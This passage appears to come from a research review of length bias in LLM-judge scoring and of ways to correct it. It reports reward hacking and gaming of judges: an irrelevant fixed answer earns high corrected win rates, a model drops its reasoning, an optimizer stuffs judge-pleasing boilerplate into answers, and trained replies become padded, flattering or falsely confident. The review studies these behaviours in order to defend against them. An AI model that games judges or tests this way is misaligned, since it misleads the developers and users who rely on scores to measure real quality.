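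The remaining bias can also differ between tasks. Lamparth and colleagues applied Huang and colleagues' calibration to five reward models and used the calibrated scores for best-of-n. On AlpacaEval, the average strength of the correlation between score and length across all answers fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers. For three of them, this preference was stronger than their length preference before calibration. On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, all five reward models favoured longer answers after calibration, and the same four had stronger correlations with length than before.

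The LC win rate of the selected answers fell below its uncalibrated level in two cases and rose above it in two others. In one case, their accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points.

### Exploiting the correction

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that giving the same irrelevant response to every instruction achieved an LC win rate of 86.5 per cent on AlpacaEval. The regression adjusts only for length, so a high LC win rate does not guarantee that the answers are relevant.

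A length correction can also introduce weaknesses. In the truncation test, selective cutting raised the corrected score above the raw one. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a related problem from training against an LLM judge. The judge ranked 16 answers to each prompt but did not see the reasoning that the model wrote before answering. The developers tried three designs to keep that reasoning short. When they rewarded the shortest reasoning, the model stopped reasoning. A design that pulled the length towards a target from both sides cut reasoning by 60 per cent and lowered the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, by more than 25 points. They settled on a one-sided penalty, which preserved quality as the judge measured it.

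Hiding the reasoning from the judge probably made the first design easy to exploit, because the model could earn the length reward without the judge seeing what it had cut. The experiment concerns reasoning, but an answer could shrink in the same way if the judge didn't notice what was missing.

An optimizer can also exploit a correction by chance. Each prompt's LC win rate depends on an estimate of how much length helped its answers, and that estimate has some error. If the optimizer tries many prompts, it tends to keep those for which the error raised the score.

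Suppose it tests each prompt on 50 instructions, and the answers are about as good as the reference answers. The standard error of the raw win rate is then about 7 points. Estimating the length effect as well multiplies this by roughly

√(1 + mean² / variance)

where the mean and variance are those of AlpacaEval's tanh length measure across the 50 answers. If the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, the multiplier is √2, and the standard error of the LC win rate is about 10 points. The best of 16 equally good prompts would appear about 18 points better than it really is, compared with about 12 points under the raw score.

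The multiplier is largest for prompts whose answers are always much longer than the reference answers, because the length difference has a high mean and low variance. Without regularization, those prompts would be the most likely to score well by chance. Regularization limits the error, but it also leaves consistently long answers with more credit than they deserve. An optimizer working against an LC win rate therefore needs to test each prompt on far more than 50 instructions, and should retest the winner on new ones.

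### A shift to formatting

The selection model can show what happens when a judge has a second bias. Let F be the amount of formatting, measured like length in standard deviations and independent of both length and quality:

S = Q + 0.5 × L + 0.5 × F

The variance of the score is now 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, and its standard deviation is about 1.225. One round of best-of-16 raises quality by 1.766 / 1.225 ≈ 1.44, and length and formatting by 0.72 each. If a correction removes the length bias completely, the score becomes Q + 0.5 × F, and the gains are 1.58 for quality and 0.79 for formatting. The table also gives the totals after four rounds, with the spread of quality halving each round.

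| Score | Rounds | Quality gain | Length gain | Formatting gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1 | 1.44 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Length bias removed | 1 | 1.58 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Uncorrected | 4 | 2.14 | 4.15 | 4.15 |
| Length bias removed | 4 | 2.45 | 0 | 5.33 |

Formatting grows faster after the correction because length no longer helps a candidate win. Before the correction, some winners were long but plainly formatted. Afterward, a candidate can win only through quality or formatting, so the correction also helps quality.

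In practice, length and formatting overlap, as they did in Chatbot Arena's votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports the same overlap in votes on Compar:IA, a French website where people compare chatbots. The estimated effect of bold text on votes fell from 20.4 to 11.0 per cent once the regression included length and features of the language.

How a length correction affects another feature depends largely on whether that feature tends to accompany long answers or short ones. In the selection model, these are the gains from one round when the judge rewards both length and the other feature at 0.5:

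| Correlation between length and the other feature | Other feature's gain, uncorrected | Other feature's gain, length bias removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| −0.5 | 0.39 | 0.79 |

Removing the length bias may slow the growth of headings and lists, which tend to accompany long answers, but it won't stop it. Answers would also keep getting a little longer, because more heavily formatted answers are usually longer. The larger risk comes from features that accompany short answers, because the correction removes the length preference that had held them back.

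### Shorter answers, higher confidence

Confidence is one such feature, because qualifications add words. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to maximize a reward model's score minus a linear length penalty. They ran four 600-step runs at each of three penalty weights. As the weight rose from zero to its highest value, the average answer shortened from 204 tokens to 170, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

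Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, fell from 56 to 41 per cent, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became less informative. Given one right and one wrong answer, the chance that the model was more confident in the right one fell from 72 to 65 per cent.

Confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues explain that penalizing length discourages hedging, which makes the wording more confident, and that reward models tend to reward confident wording. This explains the rise in confidence better than the drop in accuracy, which could have another cause, such as the loss of intermediate steps that helped the model reach the right answer. The scorer was a reward model with a fixed penalty, so the result may not carry over to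 an LLM judge with an LC win rate.

Flattery may be another such feature. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Other users had judged the writer of each post to be at fault. Responses that took the writer's side were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the post. A search for shorter answers might therefore produce more flattering ones. In the training experiment, however, the length penalty caused no significant change in sycophancy.

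### Two reports of other exploits

Chatbots trained to continue everyday conversations developed new exploits after their developers added a length-based reward. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a model to predict what a person would say next. A judge scored each reply on how closely it matched the person's actual reply in meaning and how much of that reply's information it included. The judge's scores rose steadily during training, reaching about 1.8 out of 2 for the version that reasoned before replying.

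In a blind comparison on 100 conversations, two human annotators disagreed with the judge and never preferred the trained model's reply to the real one. Before training, the model's win rate against the real replies was 36.5 per cent. The trained models wrote long, overly accommodating replies, repeated details from the conversation and asked unnecessary questions. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler exploits and added the length-based reward, but report that this "introduced other hacks".

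That remark is the study's only evidence about the correction. It includes no numbers and doesn't describe the new exploits, so the model in training could have shifted to other features or exploited the length reward itself. The judge was also small, with three billion parameters, the same size as the model in training. Gandhi and colleagues found the exploits less effective against Claude Opus 4.5, but did not train against it because of the cost.

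An optimizer can discover a judge's preference even if nobody has pointed it out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives a first-hand account of a production system that reviewed documents for compliance problems and explained each one. A judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with standard wording full of the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system became no better at identifying defects.

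The standard wording presumably made the explanations longer, but the extra passes did not come from length. A length correction might have penalized the added words and still left most of the gain. Wahi used no such correction, so the case shows only that optimizers can find judge preferences unrelated to length.

The case also rests on very little data. Wahi measured each pass rate in a single run, using models from one company, and others cannot test the internal systems. The compliance test sets, where the judge scored explanations, had at most 19 cases each. No single set of that size could produce both pass rates, so they must come from different sets or from several sets combined. The size of the jump is therefore uncertain, although the prompt is good evidence of what the optimizer did.

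### Predicting the next exploit

Developers may be able to predict which of a judge's weaknesses training will exploit first. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiply how often the starting model produces a given kind of bad answer by how often the judge wrongly accepts it, with both rates measured before training. A kind of bad answer that the judge almost always accepts may do no harm if the model never produces it.

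In Lyu and colleagues' main experiments, training exploited a weakness in 12 runs. The combined measure had ranked that weakness first in all 12, while the judge's error rate alone had done so in only 6. In four further runs, they blocked one kind of bad answer with a rule and predicted which kind would come next, correctly in three of the four. These runs closely resemble the situation after a bias correction, when the developer has dealt with one problem and wants to know what will replace it.

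The experiments used a small model and mathematics problems with reference answers, and the researchers had taught the model to produce the bad answers occasionally. Their measure also predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a different exploit later replaced the first because the judge accepted the new one more often.

The same reasoning suggests an easy check before prompt optimization. A developer could count how often headings, bold text, confident claims and similar features appear in the starting model's answers, then measure how much the corrected score rises when each is added to otherwise identical text. Features that are both common and well rewarded are the most likely to become more frequent during optimization. Markdown would often be one of them, since chat models use it freely and most of Soumik's judges favoured it.

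### Is a partial correction still worth making?

In the model with two biases, removing one still increased the quality gain after both one round and four, so these results are not a reason to return to the raw score. If each standard deviation of added length or formatting reduces an answer's value to readers by 0.1, the net gain after four rounds is 1.31 without the correction and 1.92 with it, even though formatting grows more with the correction.

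The correction would leave readers worse off after four rounds only if a standard deviation of formatting harmed them by more than 0.62, about six times the harm from length. After one round, the threshold is about 3. A partial correction is therefore very likely to help in a short search, but becomes less likely to help as the search continues and the uncorrected feature grows. Whether it helps also depends on the feature. Extra bold text is a minor nuisance, but false confidence or lower accuracy could easily harm readers six times as much as some extra words.

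In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) provide experimental support for using incomplete corrections that developers keep extending. They trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing against reward models. Every five training steps, a language model read 32 recent answers, looked for undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, and could add one of them to a list of penalized habits. A judge then checked every answer for the listed habits, and each one it found lowered the answer's reward by 0.5.

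| Training reward | Counselling benchmark, best → final | Writing benchmark, best → final |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 → 3.37 | 58.9 → 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 → 3.80 | 62.1 → 60.5 |

The penalties raised the best score on both benchmarks and reduced the later decline, but did not eliminate it. In counselling, the process found 20 habits in 200 steps. The most common ones became rarer without disappearing, so their penalties had to stay in place. Without penalties, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60 per cent, and nearly every story by the creative-writing model eventually contained the word "galactic". Developers would be unlikely to anticipate either habit when listing biases to correct.

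Baldo and colleagues use the benchmarks to estimate true quality, so the improvement is convincing only if the benchmarks don't share the reward models' biases. Still, the results support correcting known biases while continuing to look for new ones. Lamparth and colleagues' experiment shows the risk of correcting length and then monitoring only length.

### An experiment that would settle the question

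No published experiment appears to have run a long prompt search directly against an LC win rate or a style-controlled score. The closest experiments each leave out an essential part of that test. Liu and colleagues capped the length of prompts, not answers, and mostly scored accuracy. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) optimized prompts against LLM judges, but compared lenient judges with strict ones instead of raw scores with corrected ones. Prompts optimized for a lenient judge worked better with a strict judge than prompts optimized for a strict judge did with a lenient one.

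*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used length control only to evaluate models after training. QGLAS, its method for restraining length, scored 20.40 on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard-v2 under the standard evaluation. After length control, QGLAS scored 17.30 and training for quality alone scored 16.60. This suggests that restraining length need not reduce quality, but it doesn't show what would happen if an optimizer continued to optimize the length-controlled score directly.

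A direct test would run the same prompt optimizer with three different scores: the raw win rate, the raw win rate minus a penalty on answer length, and the LC win rate. Each search would start from the same prompt and use the same model, judge, instructions and number of judge calls. The experimenters would set the penalty weight beforehand by padding a sample of answers. They would repeat each search several times, because a single lucky edit can change the course of a search. Another search that accepted new prompts at random would show how much answers grow just because the optimizer tends to add instructions.

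After every step, the experimenters would use the current prompt to answer a set of instructions not used in the search. They would record the length of the answers, the number of headings, lists and bold passages, and all three scores, whichever one was guiding the search. Lamparth and colleagues' results are a reason to also measure stated confidence, and accuracy on questions with known answers. People would then compare the new answers with those from the starting prompt, without knowing which search or step had produced them.

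Together, these measurements would distinguish the possible outcomes of a search guided by the LC win rate:

| Outcome | What the measurements would show as the LC win rate rises |
|---|---|
| Real improvement | People increasingly prefer the new answers |
| Length gains survive | Answers get longer, but people don't prefer them more |
| The correction is exploited | The raw win rate and human preference stay flat or fall |
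| Other features take over | Length stays steady while formatting or confidence rises, but people don't prefer the answers more |

These outcomes can overlap, so the experimenters should also edit some of the final answers. For example, if removing the headings lowers the LC win rate but does not change people's judgments, formatting produced part of the gain.

The human comparisons would be the main expense. With three runs for each of the three scores, 20 steps per run and 150 comparisons per step, the experiment would need 27,000 comparisons. Each score would have 450 comparisons at every step, enough for a margin of error of about five points if the runs gave similar results. At the $300 per thousand that AlpacaEval's developers reported, the total would be about $8,100, though careful expert reading would cost much more.

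Blind votes can still reward padding because people have their own preference for length. Some participants should therefore use the answers instead of voting on them, for instance by following instructions or answering questions about an explanation. If longer answers won more votes but didn't help people do these tasks faster or more accurately, the experimenters would have reason to doubt that the votes measured usefulness.
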